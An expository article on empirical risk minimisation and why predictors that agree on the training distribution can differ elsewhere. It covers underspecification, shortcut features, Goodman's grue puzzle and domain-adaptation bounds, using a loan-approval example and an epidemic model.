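# Empirical risk minimisation and predictors that differ only off the training distribution

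## Risk, training data and test data

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the principle behind most supervised learning, in which a computer derives a rule from examples labelled with the right answers. Under ERM, the computer searches a set of candidate rules and keeps the one with the lowest average error on the examples. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of such procedures, explains when this rule will also do well on new cases, but its guarantees cover only cases from the same source as the examples. Two rules with the same average error on the examples may give opposite answers on cases from elsewhere.

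Suppose a lender wants to use an applicant's age and income to predict whether they will repay a loan. *Supervising Feature Influence* (Sen, Mardziel and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of this case in which young people have low incomes and older people have higher ones. The input X is the applicant's age and income, and the label Y is repayment or default. A *predictor* is a function f from inputs to outputs, so it returns "repay" or "default" for every combination of age and income, including combinations no applicant has had. Two sets of weights (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that compute the same function count as one predictor.

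Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* describes learning through three components. A generator produces inputs at random from a fixed but unknown distribution. A supervisor labels each input according to probabilities that are also fixed but unknown. A learning machine provides a set of functions to choose from. For the lender, the generator is whatever brings people to apply, the supervisor is whatever determines whether they repay or default, and the learning machine is the software with all the rules it can express. The generator and the supervisor together make up the *training distribution*, P, which fixes how often each combination of age, income and outcome occurs.

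Under P, two people of the same age and income may have different outcomes. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives the example of guessing a person's sex from their height. If 60 per cent of people 1.70 metres tall are men, any guess for that height will be wrong at least 40 per cent of the time. The lender should likewise expect some error from even the best possible rule.

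### Loss, risk and empirical risk

A *loss function*, ℓ, puts a cost on a single prediction. The simplest is 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Where the output is a number, such as the sum a borrower will pay back, the usual choice is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The *risk* of a predictor is its expected loss on data from a stated distribution, here P:

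R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The symbol E stands for the average over everything P can produce, with common cases weighing more than rare ones. Under 0–1 loss, R(f) is the probability that f misjudges the next applicant from P. The lender would like to make this number as small as possible but cannot compute it, because nobody knows P. It does have n past records (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n), and on those it can compute the *empirical risk*, also known as the training error:

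R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

Suppose there are five records, and the rule on trial predicts repayment for anyone with an income of 30,000 or more.

| Age | Income | Outcome | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 18,000 | default | default | 0 |
| 29 | 27,000 | repaid | default | 1 |
| 41 | 38,000 | repaid | repay | 0 |
| 52 | 55,000 | repaid | repay | 0 |
| 60 | 61,000 | default | repay | 1 |

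The empirical risk is (0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/5 = 0.4. Lowering the cut-off to 20,000 corrects the second row and reduces the risk to 0.2, while raising it to 40,000 adds a mistake in the third row and increases the risk to 0.6. If these three cut-offs are the only candidates, ERM returns the rule with the cut-off at 20,000.

The principle also covers much of classical statistics. Vapnik's examples include least squares (fitting a curve by minimising the sum of squared errors) and maximum likelihood (choosing the model under which the observed data are most probable).

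### Why minimising the training error lowers the risk

The case for ERM starts from the law of large numbers. If someone fixes a predictor before the sample arrives, its losses on the records are independent draws with mean R(f), and their average approaches R(f) as n grows. Hoeffding's inequality gives the speed. For losses between 0 and 1,

Pr(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With 100,000 records, this bound keeps the gap between training error and risk below 0.43 percentage points with 95 per cent probability. With five records, the bound is 61 points, so the scores of 0.2 and 0.4 above are very weak evidence about the two cut-offs.

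The inequality does not cover the predictor that ERM returns, because ERM uses the sample to choose it. An example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf shows how badly ERM can fail. Inputs are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, with label −1 below 0.5 and label 1 from 0.5 upwards. A predictor stores the training data, repeats the stored label for any input in it, and outputs 1 for every other input. Its empirical risk is zero, the lowest possible, but its risk is one half, the same as random guessing.

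Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who began working together at a Moscow control-science institute in 1962, spent years persuading colleagues that this difficulty was real. Gammerman and Vovk (2015), in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*, recount the usual objection that a probabilistic statement true of every rule must be true of the rule the algorithm picks. Chervonenkis answered that the chance of meeting someone with syphilis in Moscow is tiny but much greater at a venereal clinic, and that looking for the best rule is like going to the clinic. Searching for the lowest training error favours rules whose error on the training data is low by chance.

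They addressed this by making the guarantee depend on the number of rules searched. The first version, from 1963, covered algorithms that make no errors on the training set. A rule whose risk exceeds κ labels all n examples correctly with probability at most (1−κ)ⁿ, so the chance that any of N such rules does so is at most N(1−κ)ⁿ. With a million rules, about 1,700 examples are enough to be 95 per cent sure that a rule with no training errors has a risk of at most 1 per cent.

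The same reasoning works for rules that make some errors. Let the class contain M predictors. For each of them, Hoeffding's inequality caps the probability of a gap of ε or more at 2 exp(−2nε²). The probability that at least one of the M predictors has such a gap is no greater than the sum of the individual probabilities, which is at most 2M exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1−δ, every predictor in the class satisfies

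|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ √((ln M + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

For M = 1,000,000 predictors, n = 100,000 records and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0094, or about 0.94 percentage points, a little more than double its value for one predictor. For a trillion predictors it would be only 1.25 points, because M enters through its logarithm. Ngo, in lecture notes on the same theorem, solves for the sample size, and his formula shows that about 87,500 records are enough to keep every gap within one point. The error-free case needs only 1,700, where the required sample grows with 1/κ rather than 1/ε².

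The bound justifies ERM. If g is the largest gap between training error and risk in the class, the predictor that ERM returns has a risk at most g above its training error. That training error is no higher than the training error of the predictor with the lowest risk. The latter training error is at most g above the lowest risk, so the predictor that ERM returns has a risk within 2g of the lowest available, or 1.9 points in the example. The lowest available risk can still be high when g is small. If age and income carry little information about repayment, even the best predictor in the class will be poor, and so will the one ERM returns.

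Real classes are usually infinite. An income cut-off, for example, can take any value on the scale, so a bound that depends on ln M is no use. Gammerman and Vovk date the solution to the summer of 1966, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis give the proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). They counted the different patterns of predictions that a class can produce on a finite sample, instead of counting the predictors. On n distinct incomes, all possible cut-offs produce only n + 1 patterns. For any class, the number of patterns either keeps doubling with each extra data point, as it does when the class can memorise anything, or stays below a fixed power of n. In the second case the training error converges to the risk for all predictors in the class at once. For 100,000 records and all possible income cut-offs, the 1971 inequality gives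 a largest gap between training error and risk of about 3.6 percentage points. This is looser than the finite-class figure, partly because the constants in the inequality are cruder.

In 1962 Highleyman framed learning as minimising empirical risk, that is, choosing the rule with the fewest training errors, but he gave no rigorous argument that the procedure converges. Vapnik and Chervonenkis supplied the conditions under which it does and gave the principle its modern form. Recognition took a while. Boris Gnedenko, a leading probabilist, read their first announcement, from 1968, and told them that what they were doing was not statistics. Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013) locates "the true beginnings of Statistical Learning Theory" in that announcement.

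### The distribution behind the guarantee

The finite-class bound depends on P in two ways. The risk R(f) is an average over P, and the 95 per cent is the probability that the bound holds for a sample drawn from P. Neither number describes how the rule will perform on a different population, and any guarantee there needs further assumptions about how that population is related to P. The bound also does little to limit errors on rare cases within P. If a predictor misjudges every member of a group making up 0.1 per cent of applicants, those errors add at most 0.1 percentage points to its risk, which is well within the margin of 0.94 points.

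The usual check on a trained predictor has the same limit. Bousquet, in *Statistical Learning Theory*, points out that overfitting, an artificially good agreement with the sample, cannot be detected from the training data. Practitioners therefore set some examples aside before training, called *held-out test data*, and score the finished predictor on them. The US postal database of handwritten and printed digits that Vapnik discusses has 9,709 training examples and 2,007 test examples. A neural network that Yann Le Cun and others trained to minimise the empirical risk got 5.1 per cent of its predictions wrong, against roughly 2.5 per cent for people. Because the test examples played no part in choosing the network, the bound for a single predictor applies. With 2,007 examples, it allows an error of 3 percentage points either way. That is a worst-case figure, and for an error rate near 5 per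 cent the ordinary sampling error is closer to 1 point.

Held-out data lose this advantage once someone uses them to choose among many networks, because M then matters again. Ordinary held-out data also come from P, usually through a random split of one collection of records. A good held-out score is therefore evidence of low risk on P, but it doesn't show how the predictor behaves elsewhere.

The *support* of a distribution is the region of inputs that it gives probability to. If the lender accepts applications only from people aged 18 to 75, a 16-year-old is outside the support of P, whatever their income.

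An input is *off-distribution* if P never or almost never produces it. Each feature of such an input can look ordinary alone. If youth and low income go together as closely as in Sen and colleagues' example, a 22-year-old with an income of 90,000 is off-distribution, even though 22-year-olds and incomes of 90,000 are both common.

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution encountered in use. von Luxburg and Schölkopf list a fixed P and independent sampling among the assumptions of the standard theory. They cite drug discovery as a case where the sampling assumption fails, because chemists choose which compounds to test. Similarly, a lender has repayment records only for people it chose to lend to, but a rule trained on those records will be used on all applicants. Such a shift may introduce off-distribution inputs or only change the proportions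 of familiar ones.

*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning procedure prefer one predictor over another that fits the data equally well. In the table above, cut-offs of 20,000 and 25,000 both make one mistake. A program that tries round numbers in ascending order and keeps the first of the best cut-offs will return 20,000, so an applicant with 22,000 gets the loan because of the search order. Bousquet distinguishes two forms of assumption: a restriction on which functions the learner may consider, such as "cut-offs on income only", and a preference among the remaining functions. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf argue that some such assumption is unavoidable, because a label on one input gives no information about another input until something relates the two. The restriction can matter more than the search order. A rule that predicts repayment for everyone aged 25 or over makes the same five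 predictions as the 20,000 cut-off, so without the restriction to income, ERM provides no basis for choosing between them.

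## Which predictors the training objective cannot tell apart

A cut-off at an income of 20,000 and the rule "repay if aged 25 or over" tie on the lender's five records, but more applicants could separate them. If a 22-year-old with an income of 30,000 applies and repays, only the age rule has made a mistake. Other ties remain no matter how many applicants are drawn from P. Sen and colleagues describe these ties when they remark that risk minimisation "treats any two predictors that have identical behavior on points from the distribution interchangeably". The proof is short once the meaning of "identical behavior" is clear.

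### Same outputs, equivalence on P and equal risk

Two predictors f and g have the *same outputs on the sample* if f(x_i) = g(x_i) for every training input x_i. They are *equivalent on P* if they give the same outputs on everything P produces, except on a set of probability zero:

Pr(f(X) ≠ g(X)) = 0

They have *equal risk* if R(f) = R(g).

Equivalence on P is the strongest of these relations. It implies equal risk under any loss function and, with probability one, the same outputs on the sample. Neither converse holds. For example, von Luxburg and Schölkopf's memorising predictor matches the correct rule on every training input but has a much higher risk.

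Two predictors with equal risk can still disagree often. Suppose one rule uses only income and another only age, each is right about 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes occur independently. Both have a risk of 0.1 under 0–1 loss. With two possible labels, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens for 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of applicants. In general, two such predictors f and g cannot disagree more often than R(f) + R(g), which is 20 per cent here. If both have zero risk, this bound is zero, so they are equivalent on P.

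When labels are noisy, two predictors can both have the lowest possible risk and still differ. If people of a certain age and income repay exactly half the time, predicting repayment or default for them gives the same expected 0–1 loss, so two optimal predictors can give opposite answers for the whole group. Under squared loss, however, the best prediction at each input is the average outcome there, so any two predictors that reach the lowest possible risk are equivalent on P.

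D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, analyse a simplified neural network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training fits only the second layer. As the numbers of examples, input dimensions and units all grow, two such networks with independent random first layers come to have indistinguishable risks on P, but their predictions are almost as dissimilar as that level of risk permits. For either network, some small constant shift of the inputs roughly triples its risk and hardly affects the other network.

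### Four predictors that fit the same data

Let age be either young or older, and let income be either low or high. Half the applicants in P are young people with low incomes, who all default. The other half are older people with high incomes, who all repay. A predictor outputs either "default" or "repay" for each of the four combinations of age and income, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible predictors. A predictor has zero risk if it is correct on the two combinations that occur in P, whatever it outputs on the other two, so exactly four predictors have zero risk.

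| Predictor | Young, low income | Older, high income | Older, low income | Young, high income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | default | repay | default | repay |
| Age | default | repay | repay | default |
| AND | default | repay | default | default |
| OR | default | repay | repay | repay |

AND predicts repayment only for applicants who are older and have a high income. OR predicts it for anyone who meets at least one of those conditions. P never produces the combinations in the last two columns, so all four predictors have an empirical risk of zero on a sample of any size from P. They still differ in how much age and income influence their outputs, which is what concerns Sen and colleagues.

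Suppose the lender begins to attract young people with high incomes, and they repay. The lender could not have learned from the old records that age and AND would be wrong about all of them, and income and OR right.

The number of tied predictors rises quickly with the number of features. Ten binary features have 1,024 combinations. If P produces 1,000 of them and the features determine the label for each, then 2²⁴ predictors, about 16.8 million, have zero risk and differ only on the 24 missing combinations.

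### Why training and validation scores stay equal

If f and g are equivalent on P, then the set D of inputs on which they differ has probability zero.

The empirical risk is an average of the losses ℓ(f(x_i), y_i), so it depends on f only through its outputs at the training inputs. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) makes the same point in terms of the empirical distribution, which puts all its probability on isolated training points. With probability one, no training input lies in D, so R̂(f) = R̂(g).

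The risk on P does not separate them either. Outside D the two predictors have the same loss, so

R(f) − R(g) = E[(ℓ(f(X), Y) − ℓ(g(X), Y)) · 1(X ∈ D)] = 0

Here 1(X ∈ D) is 1 when X is in D and 0 otherwise. The expectation is zero because the quantity inside it is nonzero only on a set of probability zero. So even someone who knew P exactly and minimised the true risk would have no reason to prefer f to g.

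Held-out test data also come from P, so with probability one they contain no input in D, and f and g get the same test error. Cross-validation uses each part of the data in turn as the test set, so its test inputs come from P too. A procedure that compares predictors only by these scores has no basis for choosing f over g.

The proof also shows that arbitrarily changing any predictor's outputs in a region outside the support of P produces an equivalent predictor. Sen and colleagues use a version of this construction in which the region has a small probability ε, so the predictors are only approximately equivalent. Under 0–1 loss, their risks differ by at most ε, and the probability that none of N records falls in the region is (1 − ε)^N. If the region contains one applicant in a million, the probability that none of 100,000 training records and 20,000 test records falls in it is 0.89.

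Noise makes approximate ties harder to break. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, consider two functions that might have generated the data. Over the training distribution the functions have a root-mean-square difference of ε_W, and each label contains random noise with standard deviation σ. Someone has n examples and must decide which function produced them. Whatever method they use, for at least one of the two functions their chance of being right is no more than

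Φ(√n · ε_W / (2σ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The result covers training loss, held-out loss and cross-validation. If the noise is 100 times the difference between the functions, the limit is 52 per cent with 100 examples and 69 per cent with 10,000. With a million it is practically 100 per cent, so enough data may settle a near-tie. When the functions are equivalent on P, ε_W is zero and the limit stays at 50 per cent for any n.

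Aguilar and colleagues give the example of the sine function and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!. Between −π and π, the two curves differ by at most 0.01. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is nearly 800. They also show that a narrow strip of data just beyond the training range can distinguish two such functions if the functions diverge quickly enough there.

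### Penalties, full support and the optimiser

Many training programs minimise the empirical risk plus a penalty on the size of the weights, so the total depends on more than the predictor's outputs. Suppose the lender codes young and low income as −1 and older and high income as +1, and uses a linear predictor that forecasts repayment when w_A × age + w_I × income is positive. Age and income always have the same code in the data, so the empirical risk depends only on the sum w_A + w_I.

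For a given sum, the squared penalty w_A² + w_I² is smallest when the weights are equal. The score on both unseen combinations is then exactly zero, so whether the predictor is AND or OR depends on how the program treats a zero score. If the lender instead codes income as −2 and +2, the fit depends on w_A + 2w_I. The penalty is then smallest when the income weight is twice the age weight, which gives the income predictor, so the change of units changes which applicants get a loan. Under the original coding, a penalty on absolute values, |w_A| + |w_I|, would not determine which predictor results, because it is the same for every division of the sum between two non-negative weights.

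Input coding can also have large effects in neural networks. Aguilar and colleagues trained two identical networks on noiseless values of the sine function between −π and π. One received x itself, and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had an average error of 0.3 per cent in the training range. Between π and 3π, the error was 156 per cent for the network given x and still 0.3 per cent for the other. The second network did well because the modellers had built the function's repetition into its inputs.

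Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, measured the effect of an absolute-value penalty on census survey data. They trained models on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and tested them on Texans. One setting of the penalty left about 102 of the 711 input columns in use, and the weakest setting left about 702. The two settings gave nearly the same accuracy on held-out Californians (87.5 and 87.6 per cent, averaged over high and low earners), but on Texans the first gave 86.8 per cent and the weakest gave 77.3. The models may disagree about many individual Californians, so this is evidence only of nearly equal risk, which is a weaker condition than equivalence on P.

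Another solution is for P to cover every input. If each missing combination in the age-and-income table makes up 0.1 per cent of applicants, and repayment follows income, then the income predictor has a risk of zero, AND and OR each have a risk of 0.1 per cent, and age has a risk of 0.2 per cent. When the number of possible inputs is finite, full support means that equivalent predictors are identical. With continuous inputs, the same holds for any two continuous functions, because if they differ at one point, they also differ in a small region around it.

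Full support rules out exact ties under P, but the predictors can still tie on a real sample. In this example, a sample of 1,000 records has a 13.5 per cent chance of containing neither rare combination. Aaronson and colleagues prove a guarantee for such cases. It requires every event that is common in the new population to be at least r times as probable under P as in that population, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/r. If young people with high incomes made up 25 per cent of a new population, r could be no more than 0.004, and the lender would need about 250 times as many records.

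The optimiser, which searches for good parameter values, can also favour one predictor over another. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a standard epidemic model in which infected people transmit the disease at rate β and stay infectious for an average time D (here a number, not a set). Infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but neither parameter separately. Growth of 0.2 per day is compatible with β = 1.2 and D = 1 day, and also with β = 0.25 and D = 20 days. In the model, about 1.5 per cent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 48 per cent with the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the parameters by gradient descent, which improves them in small steps, and found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

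The predictors are therefore equivalent in empirical risk and in scores on data from P, but not necessarily under the whole training procedure, which also includes penalties, input coding and starting values. ERM theory leaves these choices open. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that the analysis holds for any implementation of the ERM rule, so its guarantees apply equally to one that returns the age predictor and one that returns the income predictor.

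### Prior odds

Bayes' rule shows what the data contribute to a choice between two predictors. For a sample S,

Pr(f | S) / Pr(g | S) = [Pr(S | f) / Pr(S | g)] × [Pr(f) / Pr(g)]

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed labels are under f and under g. If f and g have the same outputs on the sample, the ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

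Suppose someone initially believes that one of the 16 predictors of binary age and income determines the outcome exactly, and that all 16 are equally probable. After one young applicant with a low income defaults and one older applicant with a high income repays, 12 predictors have probability zero and the other four have probability one quarter each. A million more applicants from P will not change these numbers. The probability that a young person with a high income repays stays at one half, because two of the remaining predictors forecast repayment and two forecast default. Someone who initially considered "applicants with high incomes repay and the rest default" three times as probable as "older applicants repay and the rest default" would still do so after seeing the data.

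### Grue emeralds and red pixels

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a version of this problem for inductive reasoning in 1946. In Aaronson and colleagues' presentation, *grue* means green until 1 January 2030 and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses predict different colours for 2030.

Goodman argued that whether grue is more complicated than green depends on the vocabulary. Let *bleen* mean blue until 1 January 2030 and green thereafter. People whose basic colour words were grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue until 1 January 2030, and bleen thereafter", so green would be the more complicated word for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the puzzle shows that learning by induction requires a distinction between projectible predicates,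 which support predictions about unobserved cases, and non-projectible ones. Goodman suggested that green is better entrenched than grue because people have used it in more past predictions.

Aaronson and colleagues translate the puzzle into image classification. A neural network learns to distinguish cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training image. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The intended predictor outputs x. Another outputs x XOR y, which is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. In every training image y is 0, so the two predictors give the same answers. If the pixel is yellow, the XOR predictor calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

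Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody seriously expects a practical system to fail in this way, but they argue that the learning theory of the 1980s cannot explain why it doesn't. A network could represent the two predictors almost equally easily, and one could design a class of predictors in which XOR was the simpler to express, so something beyond the data and the class must favour x. They propose a preference for predictors that depend on few features, which would favour the intended rule because it depends on one feature and the XOR rule depends on two. They support this proposal with a theorem about sparse predictors.

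The example is evidence about which predictors the theory does not rule out, but it does not estimate how often trained networks behave like the XOR predictor. That frequency depends on the procedure that chooses among the candidates.

### Overfitting, weight symmetries and structural conflict

Overfitting is poor performance on new cases from P, so held-out data can reveal it and more training data usually reduce it. Equivalent predictors have the same risk, so they may all generalise perfectly to new cases from P, and more cases from P cannot tell them apart.

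The claim also differs from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method outperforms another on average over all possible target functions. Aguilar and colleagues note that an assumption such as smoothness is enough to avoid that conclusion. Their result needs only two candidate functions, which can both be smooth, and only data from outside the training range can distinguish them.

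Weight symmetries are harmless by comparison. Swapping two hidden units in a neural network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. A layer of 256 units can be ordered in 256! ways, all of which give the same output for every possible input, so it makes no difference to users which ordering training returns.

In a structural conflict, the predictor with the lowest risk on P uses a spurious feature. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. If a doctor based that judgement on information missing from the photograph, the ink helps to predict the diagnosis even when a predictor makes the best possible use of the rest of the image, so using the ink lowers the risk on P. In the clinic, the network is supposed to contribute to the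 doctor's judgement, so the ink may not be there when the network is used.

In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) works out when such a conflict arises with two binary features. The invariant feature has the same correlation with the label, γ, in every population, while the shortcut feature has a correlation ρ that varies between populations. With labels and features coded as ±1, a rule that copies the invariant feature is wrong with probability (1 − γ)/2, and a rule that copies the shortcut is wrong with probability (1 − ρ)/2. Li sets γ to 0.55 and the training value of ρ to 0.80, which gives the invariant rule a risk of 22.5 per cent and the shortcut rule a risk of 10 per cent. If ERM chooses between only these two rules, 600 examples are enough for it to select the shortcut with at least 99 per cent probability, and more data make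 this more certain.

The choice does harm only in some populations. Where ρ is 0.70, the shortcut rule has an error of 15 per cent and still beats the invariant rule. Where ρ is −0.30, its error is 65 per cent, worse than guessing. Li also shows that the conflict depends on noise in the invariant feature. If that feature predicts the label perfectly and the shortcut does not, logistic regression with a squared weight penalty gives the shortcut some weight but follows the invariant feature whenever they disagree. If both predict perfectly on the training data, the model reduces to the example of age and income, and a predictor that uses only the invariant feature is one of several with zero risk.

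D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this kind of conflict from *underspecification*, in which a training pipeline could return many predictors with equally good held-out performance. Equivalence on P is the extreme case, but nearly equal risk is enough. If a structural conflict fully explained a failure, two runs of the same pipeline should produce predictors with the same defects. Under underspecification, the defects may vary with arbitrary choices such as the random starting weights. The remedies also affect accuracy differently. A skin-cancer predictor that ignores the ink must lose some accuracy on P, but the lender can replace the age predictor with the income predictor without changing its training or test error.

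## When agreement on the training distribution fixes behaviour elsewhere

Age, income, AND and OR tie in the lender's data because the class contains every function of two binary features. A smaller class may have no ties. Suppose each predictor outputs a weighted sum of the input features, w·x. If predictors with weights w and w′ agree on an input x, then (w − w′)·x = 0. If they agree on inputs that span the space, meaning that every possible input is a weighted sum of them, then (w − w′)·x is zero for every x and the predictors are identical. If they use age and income plus a constant term, agreement on three applicants is enough to guarantee that the predictors are identical, provided the applicants do not lie on one straight line in a plot of income against age.

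This argument fails when the inputs are collinear. If every applicant's income is exactly 1,000 times their age, the records all lie on one line, and any weight on income can be replaced with 1,000 times as much weight on age without changing the predictions on those records.

Near-collinearity causes almost the same problem. If two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, a predictor that outputs the first and one that outputs the second have a mean squared difference of 2 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.02. In a population where the features are uncorrelated, that difference is 2. Genetic risk scores have this problem because many genetic variants often occur together. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear scores for pressure inside the eye, choosing different representatives from each cluster of correlated variants. The scores were about equally accurate for British test subjects,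 but their accuracy varied far more for non-British ones.

The restricted class must also contain the function that generates the labels. The labels at ten distinct inputs determine a polynomial of degree nine or less everywhere, but if they come from the sine function, that polynomial will differ from sine at other inputs.

### A small, correct model

Even a class that is small and contains the truth may leave the answer open. The epidemic model that D'Amour and colleagues fitted has only two parameters, the transmission rate β and the infectious period D, and they generated the data from the model itself. If s is the share of the population still susceptible and i the share infected, the model is

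ds/dt = −βsi,  di/dt = βsi − i/D

Early on, s is close to 1, so case counts from this period determine only β − 1/D. This difference is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 days and when β = 0.7 and D = 2 days.

The height of the peak depends on the product βD instead. Dividing the second equation by the first gives di/ds = −1 + 1/(βDs), and integrating from the start of the epidemic, where s is 1 and i is almost 0, gives i = 1 − s + ln(s)/(βD). Infections peak when new cases balance recoveries, at s = 1/(βD), so

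peak share infected = 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD)

For the first pair, βD is 3 and the peak is about 30 per cent of the population. For the second, βD is 1.4 and the peak is about 4.5 per cent.

Later data would distinguish the two pairs. Once 10 per cent of people are no longer susceptible, the growth rate is 0.9β − 1/D, which is 0.17 for the first pair and 0.13 for the second. A forecaster who needs an answer sooner has to use outside knowledge. D'Amour and colleagues note that the models behind real epidemic policy use data on how the virus behaves in patients to inform D, and data on people's contacts to inform β. If doctors know that patients are infectious for ten days, a growth rate of 0.2 implies β = 0.3.

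### Overlap between the two populations

Another approach restricts the new population rather than the class. Let Q be the distribution on which the predictor is used. Aaronson and colleagues measure the overlap between Q and the training distribution P with the *weight ratio*, ρ(ε), which is the lowest value of Pr_P(E)/Pr_Q(E) over all events E with probability at least ε under Q. The ratio lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that some event common in use was rare in training.

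A bound on the error follows in two steps. Assume that the same function f gives the true labels in both populations, and let E be the set of inputs on which a predictor h differs from f. If Pr_Q(E) is at least ε, the definition gives Pr_P(E) ≥ ρ(ε) · Pr_Q(E). Dividing by ρ(ε), and allowing for the case where Pr_Q(E) is below ε, gives

Pr_Q(E) ≤ max(ε, Pr_P(E)/ρ(ε))

The argument also applies when E is the set on which two predictors disagree. If they are equivalent on P and ρ(ε) > 0, they disagree on a set with Q-probability less than ε.

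Suppose a group makes up 1 per cent of the lender's training data and 50 per cent of later applicants, while the mix of people inside the group and the mix outside it stay the same. For any ε up to 0.5, the weight ratio is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. A predictor with a risk of 0.5 per cent on P may make all its mistakes in this group, misjudging half the group's members. It is then wrong about 25 per cent of later applicants, which is the limit of 0.005/0.02. A predictor with the same risk on P that makes all its mistakes outside the group is wrong about roughly 0.25 per cent of later applicants.

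A lower ratio requires a larger sample. To keep the error on Q below 1 per cent when ρ is 0.02, the risk on P has to be below 0.02 per cent. For a class of a million rules and a rule with no training errors, the number of examples needed rises from about 1,700 to about 84,000.

If Q puts probability ε or more outside the support of P, ρ(ε) is zero and the bound gives no limit. Aaronson and colleagues concede that this condition excludes most cases people care about in practice.

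### The domain-adaptation bound

The weight ratio takes account of every event, including events that have nothing to do with the predictors under consideration. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, look only at events on which two predictors in the class disagree. Their bound holds for every predictor h in a class H:

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½d(P, Q) + λ

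R_P(h) and R_Q(h) are the error rates of h on the two distributions. The training data provide an estimate of R_P(h).

Two predictors h and h′ in H may disagree more often under one distribution than under the other. The second term, ½d(P, Q), is the largest difference between Pr_P(h ≠ h′) and Pr_Q(h ≠ h′) over all such pairs. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the idea to other loss functions under the name *discrepancy distance*.

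The last term, λ, is the lowest value of R_P + R_Q that any one predictor in H achieves. It is large when no predictor in H has low risk on both populations.

To prove the bound, let h* be the predictor that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on an input from Q, either h* is wrong there too or h and h* disagree, so R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(h*) plus the frequency of disagreement under Q. That frequency is at most ½d more than the frequency of disagreement under P. The frequency under P is at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the three terms of the bound.

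The discrepancy term also limits the harm from ties, because two predictors in H that are equivalent on P can disagree on at most a share ½d of Q. The lender could estimate d from the ages and incomes of new applicants, without waiting to see who repays. But estimating λ requires repayment records from Q, and Ben-David and colleagues observe that someone with enough of those would not need the old data.

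½d is often close to its maximum of 1, because it depends on the worst pair of predictors in the class. In the red pixel puzzle, "dog" and "dog XOR yellow pixel" never disagree in training and always disagree once the pixel is yellow. Any class that contains both has ½d = 1, so the bound allows an error of 100 per cent for every predictor, including one that ignores the pixel. Aaronson and colleagues argue that the condition for a small discrepancy is almost never met in cases of practical interest.

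Ben-David and colleagues met the same difficulty when they classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, training on one type of product and testing on clothing. When they trained on book or DVD reviews, their estimate of the distance was well above one half, so the bound did not guarantee better accuracy than guessing. If anything, the estimate was too low, because it came from a linear classifier trained to tell the two kinds of review apart, and a better classifier could only increase it.

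The full theorem also includes an allowance for estimating d from a sample. This allowance grows with the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The linear classifiers used 1,600 words and word pairs as features, so their VC dimension was 1,601. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each type, the allowance is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews of each type.

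The bound did rank the sources correctly, as those further from clothing led to more errors on clothing reviews. It also roughly indicated how useful labels from Q are. At a distance of 0.715, the approximation implies that someone with about 3,130 labelled clothing reviews should ignore the other reviews, however many there are.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that assuming *covariate shift* cannot replace either a small d or a small λ, even for a cleverer learner. Covariate shift, the usual candidate for a replacement, means that the probability of each label given the input is the same under P and Q, so only the mix of inputs changes.

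The learner may use any number of labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q, in any way. The first theorem assumes covariate shift and a small λ, and applies to classes that behave like cut-offs on at least part of the input space. The second assumes covariate shift and a small d, and applies to any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. In both cases, there are distributions P and Q such that, for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling function satisfies the assumptions and gives the learner an error of at least one half on Q, with probability at least one half. A small d and a small λ together are sufficient for learning, even with plain ERM, and the covariate shift assumption is then unnecessary.

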